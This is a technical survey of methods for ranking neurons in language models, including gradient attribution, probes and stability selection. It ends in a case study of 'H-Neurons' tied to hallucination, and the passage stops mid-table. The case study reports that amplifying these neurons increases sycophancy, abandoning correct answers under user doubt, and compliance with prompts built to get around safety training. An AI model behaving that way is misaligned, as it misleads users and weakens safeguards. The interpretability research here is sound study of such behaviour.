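Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another prompt. Let x be the original prompt and x′ a paired prompt that changes the behaviour, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The score is

(aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

with the gradient taken on x. This estimates how much M would fall after the replacement. Some studies reverse the subtraction, which only flips the sign. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues identify it with input times gradient, a 2017 method that interpretability researchers later rediscovered under the new name.

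Pairing prompts removes whatever the two prompts have in common from a neuron's score. Suppose a neuron that promotes verbs in general has an activation of 3.0 after "The parents" and 2.8 after "The parent", with a gradient of 0.5. Activation times gradient gives it a score of 1.5, while attribution patching gives it 0.1. The lower score is appropriate if we are looking for neurons that represent grammatical number. But if a neuron has the same activation on both prompts, attribution patching gives it a score of zero, even when the model couldn't produce the right verb without the neuron.

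The method also has the errors of a first-order estimate, because it assumes the slope at x holds all the way to the activation on x′. It requires a suitable second prompt, which is easy to write for singular and plural nouns. But in their study of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues note that for many interesting behaviours researchers have no hypothesis from which to construct pairs. They therefore also tested scores that replace aᵢ(x′) with zero, which turns attribution patching into activation times gradient.

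### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path instead of relying on the slope at one end. The method originally attributed a network's output to its inputs. For an input x, a baseline x′ and an output function F, the score of input coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. Researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along this line. If F is flat near x but steep closer to the baseline, the average includes gradients from the steep part.

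Integrated gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness that activation times gradient and ablation lack. Suppose M is the product of two activations, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, so M = 6. Zeroing either neuron lowers M by 6, and activation times gradient correctly gives each neuron a score of 6. These scores add up to 12, twice the output. If we instead move both activations from zero together, the average gradients are 1.5 and 1, so integrated gradients gives each neuron 3. These scores add up to the output, but each is half the effect of ablating that neuron. With ten evenly spaced points from α = 0.1 to α = 1, the numerical estimate of each score is 3.3 instead of 3.

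A neuron isn't an input, so applying the method to neurons requires another choice. Arora and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- Conductance moves the model's input along the path. At each step it multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient, and then adds up the steps.
- IG-inputs uses the same path, but multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's total change.
- IG-activations moves the activations themselves from their baseline values to their current ones.

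Conductance follows from the original formula by the chain rule. IG-inputs matches it only if the neuron's activation changes at a steady rate. If the activation rises along the path and then returns to where it started, IG-inputs scores the neuron zero, while conductance may not. In tests on attention heads and whole MLPs, Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that the two methods' scores strongly agreed, so in practice activations may change steadily enough for IG-inputs to approximate conductance.

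With IG-activations, moving one neuron alone would give its exact ablation effect, because integrating a slope recovers the total change. But scoring every neuron this way would require a separate path for each. The method is computationally practical only when many neurons move together, and each score is then a share of their joint effect, as in the product example.

Integrated gradients with m steps takes m forward and m backward passes. Arora and colleagues used ten steps. Expected gradients, a variant that needs less compute, takes the gradient at one random point on the path for each example and gives the same result on average. All versions depend on the baseline and the path, and intermediate points may be combinations of activations that never occur when the model processes real text.

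### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but changes how gradients pass through the model's nonlinear operations. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes the output backwards through a network in a way that preserves its total. The model first runs normally on the prompt. For the backward pass, we then treat certain values from that run as constants, which turns the nonlinear operations into linear ones. Arora and colleagues list the replacements for Llama 3:

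| Operation | Original computation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each block | xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²) | The denominator becomes a constant |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in the gated MLP | x × σ(x) | σ(x) becomes a constant |
| Attention, which combines vectors from different tokens | Σₖ A_qk vₖ | The attention weights A_qk become constants |

The constants equal the values from the original run, so the replacement model gives the same output on that prompt. Only its gradients differ. The score is

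(aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M_replacement/∂aᵢ

or aᵢ × ∂M_replacement/∂aᵢ with a zero baseline.

The SiLU curve has its lowest point near x = −1.28, where its value is about −0.28 and its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient through that point is therefore zero, even though setting x to zero would raise the output by 0.28. The SiLU replacement holds σ(x) constant. The slope is then 0.22, the same as that of the straight line from the origin to that point on the curve. Multiplying this slope by x gives exactly the curve's value, −0.28, so for this one operation the replacement gives the exact effect of setting x to zero.

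The one nonlinearity left after the replacements is in the gated MLP, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input, as in the example with activations 2 and 3. Input times gradient would double the total at every such multiplication, so RelP divides the gradient by two there, a step called the half rule. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the scores have the completeness property of integrated gradients, without needing to average over a path.

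Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts describe two people going somewhere and one giving the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gap may be smaller for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues mention a conjecture that gradient estimates are worse for large components, because replacing them causes bigger and less linear changes.

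The replacements also leave some real effects out of the scores. A neuron may matter because it changes which earlier token a later attention head attends to, but RelP holds the attention weights constant, so the neuron's score doesn't include this effect. A neuron may also add such a long vector that RMSNorm scales down everything else, and RelP leaves that out too. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested a variant that lets gradients pass through the attention weights, but it no longer preserves the total.

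### Choices that change the ranking

Two studies can use the same formula on the same model and still get different rankings, partly because they use different baselines. All the first-order scores have the form (aᵢ − bᵢ) × gradient, where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and the baseline bᵢ is zero, an average or the activation on another prompt. The neuron from the first section has an average activation of 2.5 and an activation of 2.6 on the current prompt. With a gradient of 0.4, it scores 1.04 against a zero baseline and 0.04 against its mean. An inactive neuron always scores zero against a zero baseline, but it can score highly against its mean if it is usually active. A ranking that uses one baseline is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of an ablation that uses another.

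The choice of output target also matters. Shilov and colleagues tried activation times gradient with three targets and measured the share of prompts for which they found a small group of neurons that passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency in at least one layer. The share was 9.94% with the log probability of the model's top prediction, 8.88% with the log probability of the token that actually came next in the text, and 8.74% with the margin between the top two predictions. Kramár and colleagues point out that a logit difference may suit gradient estimates better than a log probability because it is linear in the final logits. But it also depends on which alternative token is chosen, and that choice can be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible.

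Shilov and colleagues score neurons only at the final token. They note that for the prompt "2+5=", this would miss neurons that process the numbers at earlier positions. Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron at each position as a separate unit, which preserves that information. But researchers who want one score per neuron then have to combine its scores across positions, and positive and negative scores may cancel.

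The same issue arises when averaging over prompts. Suppose neuron A scores +1 on every prompt, while neuron B scores +2 on half of them and −2 on the rest. Averaging signed scores gives 1 for A and 0 for B, while averaging absolute scores gives 1 for A and 2 for B, which reverses their order. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging so that a neuron's opposite effects don't cancel. But random errors no longer cancel either, so a neuron with noisy estimates can rise in the ranking. Arora and colleagues average signed scores, which favours neurons that consistently support the chosen answer.

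Finally, researchers have to choose a cutoff. Shilov and colleagues keep the top five neurons in each layer for each prompt, which has the same drawback as the per-layer quota that Chang and colleagues used with masks. In a case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues instead keep every neuron whose score is at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's top five logits. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this rule selected 257 neurons. Keeping a fixed number of neurons gives sets of equal size, which makes overlaps easier to compare, while a threshold lets the number vary with how widely the scores are spread.

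## Why do the two kinds of ranking disagree?

Sparse and dense methods can pick different neurons even when both work as intended. An artificial model with four neurons shows how this happens, and its rankings can all be calculated by hand.

### Four neurons

Let the label y be +1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half. Let e and f be independent noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The neurons have these activations:

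- A = y + e
- B = y + e
- C = e
- D = 3y + 6f

The model's output is M = A + B, where neurons A and B are exact copies of each other. Neuron C contains the noise in A and B but not the label, and neuron D contains the label plus a lot of its own noise. C and D don't affect the output.

The noise averages out of the activation difference, which leaves 2 for A and B, 0 for C and 6 for D.

For the probes, linear regression is easier to solve by hand than logistic regression, and it can use the same penalties. A perfect fit requires w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C + w_D·D = y on every example. The terms in f, y and e must each match:

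- f: 6w_D = 0, so w_D = 0
- y: w_A + w_B + 3w_D = 1, so w_A + w_B = 1
- e: w_A + w_B + w_C = 0, so w_C = −1

Among the perfect fits, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights gives A and B ½ each. Its squared weights add up to 1.5, compared with 2 if B gets none and A gets the full weight. The smallest sum of absolute weights is 2, and every split between A and B with no negative weights reaches it. The L1 penalty therefore keeps C but doesn't determine how A and B share the rest. In real data, where two neurons are never exact copies, small amounts of noise determine which one the penalty keeps.

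The gradient of M is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. Multiplying by the activation difference gives scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0. These scores are exact because M is linear. For example, changing A's activation from its value at y = +1 to its value at y = −1, with the same noise, lowers M by 2.

| Neuron | Activation difference | L2 weight | L1 weight | Gradient × difference | Effect of replacing the activation |
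|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | ½ | 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | ½ | 1 minus A's weight | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Activation difference ranks D first, the L2 probe ranks C first, and only the gradient score ranks A and B first. Even two label-based methods can select pairs with no neuron in common. For example, the L1 probe might keep B and C, while the top two by activation difference are D and A if the tie between A and B is broken in favor of A.

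The probe weights in the table are the limit as the penalty approaches zero, and a stronger penalty changes their order. If the L2 probe minimises half the mean squared error plus ½λ Σᵢ wᵢ², then |w_C| = 2w_A/(1 + λ), so C ranks first when λ is below 1. A and B rank first when λ is between 1 and about 15.2, and D ranks first above that. An L1 probe with a penalty of λ Σᵢ |wᵢ| selects D alone when λ is between 0.86 and 3. As λ falls, A or B enters at 0.86, and C enters only at 0.29.

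A probe's accuracy may not reveal a change in the features it relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a logistic probe that predicts whether statements are true. Its training accuracy was between 0.980 and 1.000 at four penalty strengths, including no penalty, but the features it relied on depended on the penalty, so the study left the probe out of its main analysis.

### Correlated neurons

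The first cause of disagreement is that the two penalties treat neurons with similar activations differently. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that any strictly convex penalty, such as L2, gives identical inputs identical weights. With the L1 penalty, any split of their combined weight is an equally good solution. Unlike L1, the L2 penalty also tends to give similar weights to highly correlated inputs, which is called the grouping effect.

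Near-copies behave much like exact copies. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) analyses the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, with three inputs. Two are equally good noisy measurements of a strong hidden signal, and the third is a weaker signal. As the penalty falls, one of the two noisy measurements enters the model first, and each is equally likely to do so. With high probability, the weaker signal enters next, because the second measurement adds little to the first. This holds for large samples when the measurement noise is small and the hidden signal is stronger than the third input, but not by too much.

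When neurons are correlated, an L1 probe chooses among them arbitrarily, while an L2 probe spreads the weight across them, so each gets less. The two probes can therefore disagree. For example, Cavus and colleagues found that at most a quarter of the neurons selected by L1 were among the top neurons ranked by L2. Correlated neurons can also make both probes disagree with activation difference, which does not lower a neuron's score when other neurons are similar to it.

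Because the activations of A and B are correlated, a probe needs only one of them to predict the label. But in the model, each neuron adds its own term to M, so changing either one changes the output. An L1 probe that gives B zero weight therefore leaves out one of the two neurons that produce the output.

### Neurons that cancel noise

Neuron C is useful to a probe only because it cancels the noise in A and B. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls an input like C a suppressor variable, a term from statistics. A suppressor variable has no association with the label by itself, but is associated with it once another input is known.

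Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they interpret classifiers trained on measurements from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one sensor picks up a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both get weights of equal size. In another example, the uninformative sensor gets twice the weight of the informative one. Using both sensors raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92, so the large weight isn't a fitting error.

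Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which is a set of weights for extracting a signal, from an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. For a probe with a single output s, the conversion is

patternᵢ = Σⱼ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) wⱼ / Var(s) = Cov(aᵢ, s) / Var(s)

In the four-neuron example, the fitted probe's output is y, which has a variance of 1. The patterns of A, B, C and D are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 3, half of their activation differences. The conversion replaces C at the top of the ranking with D, which also has no effect on the output.

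The researchers also ran a simulation with 64 sensors in which they knew where the signal was. They compared each method's scores with the true pattern across 100 datasets:

| Score | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| L1 weights | 0.65 |
| L2 weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each sensor with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance with the label, and patterns converted from weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

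All the classifiers, including the L1 one, put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid that contained no signal. Those weights reappeared consistently when the researchers repeated the experiment.

Language models show a similar gap between weights and patterns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The activation pattern and the difference between class means pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The median similarity between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also varied more with the questions used for training. The probes used whole hidden-state vectors rather than MLP neurons, but the same algebra applies to both.

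The gap doesn't show which vector has more influence on the model. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how the direction found by logistic regression can tilt away from the one that represents truth when the statements also vary along another, overlapping direction. Its difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, but their directions had more effect on the model's outputs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) varied a single parameter to move gradually from a filter to a pattern. Results on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, improved steadily as the vector approached the pattern. Both results support using activation difference over probe weights, although they concern directions rather than rankings of single neurons.

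Real rankings also usually overlap more than the ones in the example. Antverg and Belinkov compared rankings based on activation difference, the weights of a linear probe, and a classifier that assumes activations are normally distributed. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. The three top-100 lists always shared more dimensions than the 1.69 expected by chance. The two lists that overlapped most were usually those from activation difference and the linear probe. Most of the dimensions that a probe weights heavily may therefore carry information about the label themselves, while only some cancel noise.

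### Differences of scale

D has the highest activation difference partly because its activations are large. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group reduces D's score to 1 and leaves A and B at 2. If the noise is normally distributed, D alone would have an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.92 for A, so AUROC also ranks A above D.

The scale of a neuron's activation can also be arbitrary. In a gated MLP, we could multiply the input weights kᵢ by 10 and divide the output vector vᵢ by 10. The activation would be ten times as large, but the term aᵢvᵢ would stay the same, and so would the model's output. The activation difference would also be ten times as large, and an L1 probe would be more likely to select the neuron. The standardised difference would not change. The gradient times the activation difference would not change either, because the gradient would be a tenth as large.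 Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require a similar property of methods that score a network's inputs. They call it implementation invariance, and it means that two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores.

However, standardising can understate a signal that overlaps with other activity. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, covariance recovered the true pattern better than correlation, which divides by each sensor's total variation. The signal was equally strong in two corners of the grid, but a strong distractor overlapped one of them, and the correlation there dropped sharply. A neuron that contributes to many behaviours might rank lower after standardising for the same reason.

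Small activations cause a different problem when a probe has no penalty. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses linear regression probes along principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The weight on each direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0002, which could easily arise by chance, gets a weight of 2, while one with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. The study found that such probes can put a lot of weight on directions that have no effect on the output. An L2 penalty adds λ to the denominator. With λ = 0.01, the first weight falls to about 0.02 and the second barely changes.

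### Information that the output doesn't depend on

In the four-neuron example, the probe predicts y perfectly. The model's output is 2y + 2e, which has the same sign as y only about 84% of the time if the noise is normally distributed. The probe does better than the model because it uses C to remove noise that the model leaves in, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show what the model uses.

If we label examples by the model's own behaviour, as Gao and colleagues do, we fit the probe to M instead of y. C then drops out, since w_A + w_B = 2 gives a perfect fit without it. But the probe can still rank a neuron with no effect first. Suppose the model also has a neuron E that equals A + B and has an output vector of zero, so that it predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. An L1 probe would select E alone, because a weight of 1 on E has half the penalty of a total weight of 2 on A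 and B. An L2 probe would give E a weight of ⅔ and A and B ⅓ each, so both probes would rank E first, although it is the only neuron with no effect.

Real neurons rarely have output vectors of exactly zero, so in practice it matters how closely probe weights follow effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the two for directions found by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. For the directions the paper selected, the effect of a small intervention was only a few percent of the probe's coefficient. The effect and the coefficient had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of direction-task pairs, though some of this disagreement may come from sampling noise.

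### Saturation

Gradient scores gave the right answer in the four-neuron example because the output was linear. They can fail when either of two neurons is enough to produce the output. Suppose A and B are both 1 when the behaviour is present and both 0 when it is absent, and that

M = min(1, A + B)

When the behaviour is present, A + B = 2, so M = min(1, 2) = 1. A small change in either neuron doesn't change M, so both gradients are zero. Ablating either neuron alone leaves M at min(1, 1) = 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network that responds in this way to show that gradients and single ablations can both miss inputs that matter.

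Integrated gradients recovers the effect if both activations rise from zero together. At a fraction α of the way along the path, A and B both equal α. Each gradient is 1 until A + B reaches 1, at α = ½, and 0 after that. The average gradient is ½, so each neuron scores ½ and the scores add up to the full change in M.

This result depends on the path. If A rises to 1 before B starts to rise, A gets the whole score, and the reverse order gives it to B. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

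Moving one neuron at a time misses the same effects as ablating one neuron. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons in BERT that express a particular fact. They scored each neuron by raising it from zero to its actual activation while leaving the others unchanged. In the saturation example, A would rise from 0 to 1 while B stayed at 1, so M would stay flat and A would score zero.

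| Method, with the behaviour present | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablating one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, A and then B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both together | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Attribution patching scores depend on which prompt supplies the gradient. On the prompt where the behaviour is absent, A + B = 0 and both gradients are 1, so each neuron scores 1. This correctly estimates the effect of switching on either neuron alone, which is enough to produce the behaviour. On the prompt where the behaviour is present, both neurons score zero because neither is necessary.

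A label-based ranking does better here. Both neurons have an activation difference of 1, so ranking by activation difference finds both. An L1 probe would keep only one, and a researcher who ablated that one would see no change in the output. The researcher might conclude that the neuron only predicts the behaviour, even though it can produce the behaviour by itself. Real models also have this kind of redundancy. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that favour vowel-initial words.

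Integrated gradients handles some combinations of inputs poorly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(a₁, a₂) with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. The output equals a₁ all along the straight path from the baseline, so a₁ gets the entire score and a₂ gets none. But setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Raising the inputs one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each a score of ½.

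### Can the elastic net or stability selection fix the L1 ranking?

If the main problem with L1 is that it chooses arbitrarily between similar neurons, a better statistical method might solve it. The elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties, removes the arbitrary choice. In the four-neuron example, the L1 penalty is the same for every split of the weight between A and B, but the L2 penalty is smallest when the split is equal, so each gets ½. Unlike the lasso, the elastic net can also select more neurons than there are examples.

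The strength of the grouping effect depends on how similar the neurons are. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie prove that the difference between the weights, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the target, is at most

√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty. The numerator is 0.14 when ρ = 0.99 and 0.77 when ρ = 0.7. The guarantee is therefore strong for near-copies and much weaker for neurons that are only moderately correlated.

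However, the elastic net keeps C in the four-neuron example, since no perfect fit is possible without it. A much stronger L2 penalty removes C. As λ₂ grows, the elastic net approaches a simpler method that scores each neuron by its own association with the label and drops those below a threshold. With standardised activations, the correlations with the label are 0.71 for A and B, 0.45 for D and 0 for C. A threshold between 0.45 and 0.71 would select exactly A and B, but only because D is noisy. If D were 3y + f, its correlation would be 0.95 and it would rank first despite having no effect on the output.

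Stability selection addresses a different problem, that a slightly different sample can produce a different set of neurons. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose the following procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the examples and fit the lasso to it.
2. Repeat this many times, for example 100, and record how often each input gets a non-zero weight.
3. Keep the inputs whose selection rate passes a threshold.

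Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most q²/((2π − 1)p), where q is the average number of inputs selected per run, π is the threshold and p is the number of inputs. With ten neurons selected per run, a threshold of 0.9 and the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the limit is about 0.0004. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes a later variant that splits the examples into pairs of non-overlapping halves. The same limit holds for this variant, even with a single pair.

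Stability selection can filter out chance associations. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested it on data from 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so any association with a shuffled gene was accidental. A lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes, while the first four genes that stability selection picked were all unshuffled.

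But stability selection makes the problem with copies worse. If the lasso keeps A in half the runs and B in the other half, each has a selection rate of 50%. When the penalty is weak enough to include C, the lasso selects it in nearly every run. A threshold of 60% would then return C and discard both neurons that produce the output. Faletto and Bien show this vote-splitting in a simulation with ten good measurements of one strong signal, ten weaker signals and 80 noise inputs. Many of the weaker signals had higher selection rates than the good measurements, although any of those measurements would have been a better predictor.

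Their solution, cluster stability selection, groups correlated inputs and counts how often the lasso selects at least one member of each group. A and B would then have a combined rate of nearly 100%. The method requires knowing the groups or estimating them from the data, and C would still pass the threshold. The limit on false selections doesn't exclude C either, because a selection counts as false only if the input's true weight in predicting the label is zero, and C's is −1. A neuron can be a stable choice because it reliably cancels noise, like the empty corner that consistently receives weight in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues.

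No label-based method can rule out this kind of error, because all of them use only activations and labels. Suppose a second model has the same four neurons with the same activations, but its output is A + B − 2C. The noise now cancels, so the output is always 2y, which has the right sign. Setting C to zero brings the noise back and gives the output the wrong sign about 16% of the time, whereas in the first model it has no effect. Yet activation difference, L1 and L2 probes, the elastic net and stability selection would give the same scores for both models.

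Only some output-based scores distinguish the two models. Multiplying the gradient by the activation difference still gives C a score of zero, because C's average activation is the same for both labels. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives C a score of −2e on each example. These scores average to zero unless the researcher takes their absolute values first.

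## How well do "hallucination neurons" hold up when the ranking method changes?

Researchers have compared sparse and dense rankings of the same neurons in work on H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues selected these neurons with an L1 probe in six models. Later studies repeated the selection with a different penalty, different data or a different measure of activity. The probes still detect hallucinations in most of these studies, at least on factual questions, but they often select different neurons.

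### How the L1 probe selects H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model and kept only the questions it got right every time, or wrong every time without refusing to answer. This gave them 1,000 examples of each kind. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then marked the tokens that contained the answer, such as a name, so that the probe could ignore filler like "The answer is".

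The probe's inputs are not activations but a measure called CETT, which compares the length of the vector a neuron writes with the length of the whole MLP output:

CETTᵢ = ‖aᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖ = |aᵢ|‖vᵢ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.5 to an MLP output of length 10, its CETT is 0.05. Unlike activation difference, CETT doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activation. But like activation magnitude, it ignores direction, so two neurons with the same CETT can push the model towards opposite answers. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a measure of causal efficacy.

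For each response, the researchers average a neuron's CETT over the answer tokens, and separately over all the other tokens. Each response therefore gives two training examples, for a total of 4,000. Only the 1,000 examples from the answer tokens of wrong responses get the label 1. The other 3,000 get the label 0, which discourages the probe from selecting neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout a response. (The printed formula for the labels swaps right and wrong answers, but the text around it makes the intended rule clear.)

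H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, meaning that a larger contribution makes the probe more likely to predict a hallucination. In the four-neuron example, this rule would exclude neuron C, which only cancels noise, because its weight is −1. But the rule can also select such a neuron. If A and B were both −y + e instead of y + e, a perfect fit would give them a total weight of −1 and C a weight of +1, so only C would qualify.

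Penalty strength also matters. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. A value that kept neurons the model needs for correct answers would therefore score poorly. So although the probe's weights come from labels, the number of neurons kept depended partly on the effect of suppressing them.

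### Detection

Gao and colleagues tested the probes on new questions, with one sampled response per question and equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They used questions from TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name. They also trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of responses that each probe classified correctly, with H-Neurons first and random neurons second.

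| Model | Share of neurons selected | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
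| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every case except Llama 3.1 8B on invented things, where they did worse than guessing. The sets are tiny, with about nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (0.002%) and about 35 in Gemma 3 4B (0.010%).

Random sets of this size are easy to beat. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) measured how the advantage changes with set size. It ranked all the neurons in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a dense, label-based score, a variant of activation difference multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector. Activity was measured at the last prompt token, before the model begins its answer. On TriviaQA, the top-ranked neurons beat random neurons from the same layers at every set size from 4 to 256, and the gap was widest for the smallest sets.

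With thousands of neurons, the advantage of the top-ranked neurons disappeared. On the dataset used for the ranking, random neurons from across the model gave an average AUROC of 0.829 in Mistral, compared with 0.825 for the same number of top-ranked neurons. The figures were 0.753 and 0.738 in Qwen, and 0.768 and 0.753 in Llama. Many neurons therefore carry some information about whether an answer will be wrong. A small top-ranked set can beat random neurons because it captures this information efficiently, even if the information is spread across the model.

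### Scaling H-Neurons up and down

To test whether H-Neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model generated its responses. They expected the neurons to promote what they call over-compliance, a tendency to go along with a prompt at the expense of truth or safety. They measured it in four ways:

- False premises: how often the model answers a question about, say, a cat's feathers without pointing out the mistake.
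- Misleading context: how often the model gives the answer supported by a made-up passage in the prompt.
- Sycophancy: how often the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one after the user expresses doubt.
- Harmful instructions: how often the model gives harmful information in response to a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, going from complete suppression to triple strength raised compliance by about 7 to 9 points. The rise wasn't always steady, and sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B, for example, rose and then fell.

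The detection experiments included random neurons, but Gao and colleagues report no such control for the scaling experiments. They compare the scaled model only with the same model at other values of α, which can't show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in general. Tripling the strength of a few dozen neurons may make the model reason less well, and so abandon more correct answers or overlook more false premises. In the misleading-context test, the prompt asks the model to answer from the passage, so a higher score could mean that the model is following instructions better.

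Suppressing and amplifying H-Neurons tended to move compliance in opposite directions, which general damage wouldn't normally do. This is some evidence for a real effect on compliance, but it doesn't show that H-Neurons cause factual hallucinations, since none of the four tests measures how often the model gets an ordinary question wrong.

### Five diagnostic tests

Cavus and colleagues proposed five tests for claims that a sparse set of neurons is responsible for a behaviour. The first three measure whether the selected set is unique and stable. They applied these to L1-selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of general questions from the web.

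| Test | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation: selected neurons whose correlation with some unselected neuron is above 0.7 or below −0.7 | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Stability: mean Jaccard overlap between sets selected from five resampled versions of the data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Penalty: L1-selected neurons that are also in the equally large top set of an L2 probe | Below 50% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

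The fourth test compares the effect of changing the selected neurons with the effect of changing random neurons from the same layers. The fifth repeats the selection on other datasets and models, where an average overlap near zero is a warning sign. Cavus and colleagues describe the thresholds as practical guidelines, not principled limits.

All three datasets failed the first three tests, although BioASQ came close to passing the second. Detection also worked best on BioASQ, with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open.

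The correlation result is the hardest to interpret. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate, which is what we would expect if the L1 penalty picks one neuron from each group of similar ones. But the study gives no corresponding figure for random neurons. Many of those may also have a correlate above 0.7, because each has hundreds of thousands of possible partners. CETT also adds some correlation, since it divides the contributions of all neurons in a layer by the same number. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron accounts for only about half of the variance in the other, so the two may be far from interchangeable.

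#### How low is the overlap between L1 and L2?

The L1 and L2 probes disagree about most neurons, but they agree far more often than two random selections would. The k²/D formula gives the number of neurons that two random sets of size k would share among Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons:

| Dataset | Set size | Shared neurons | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
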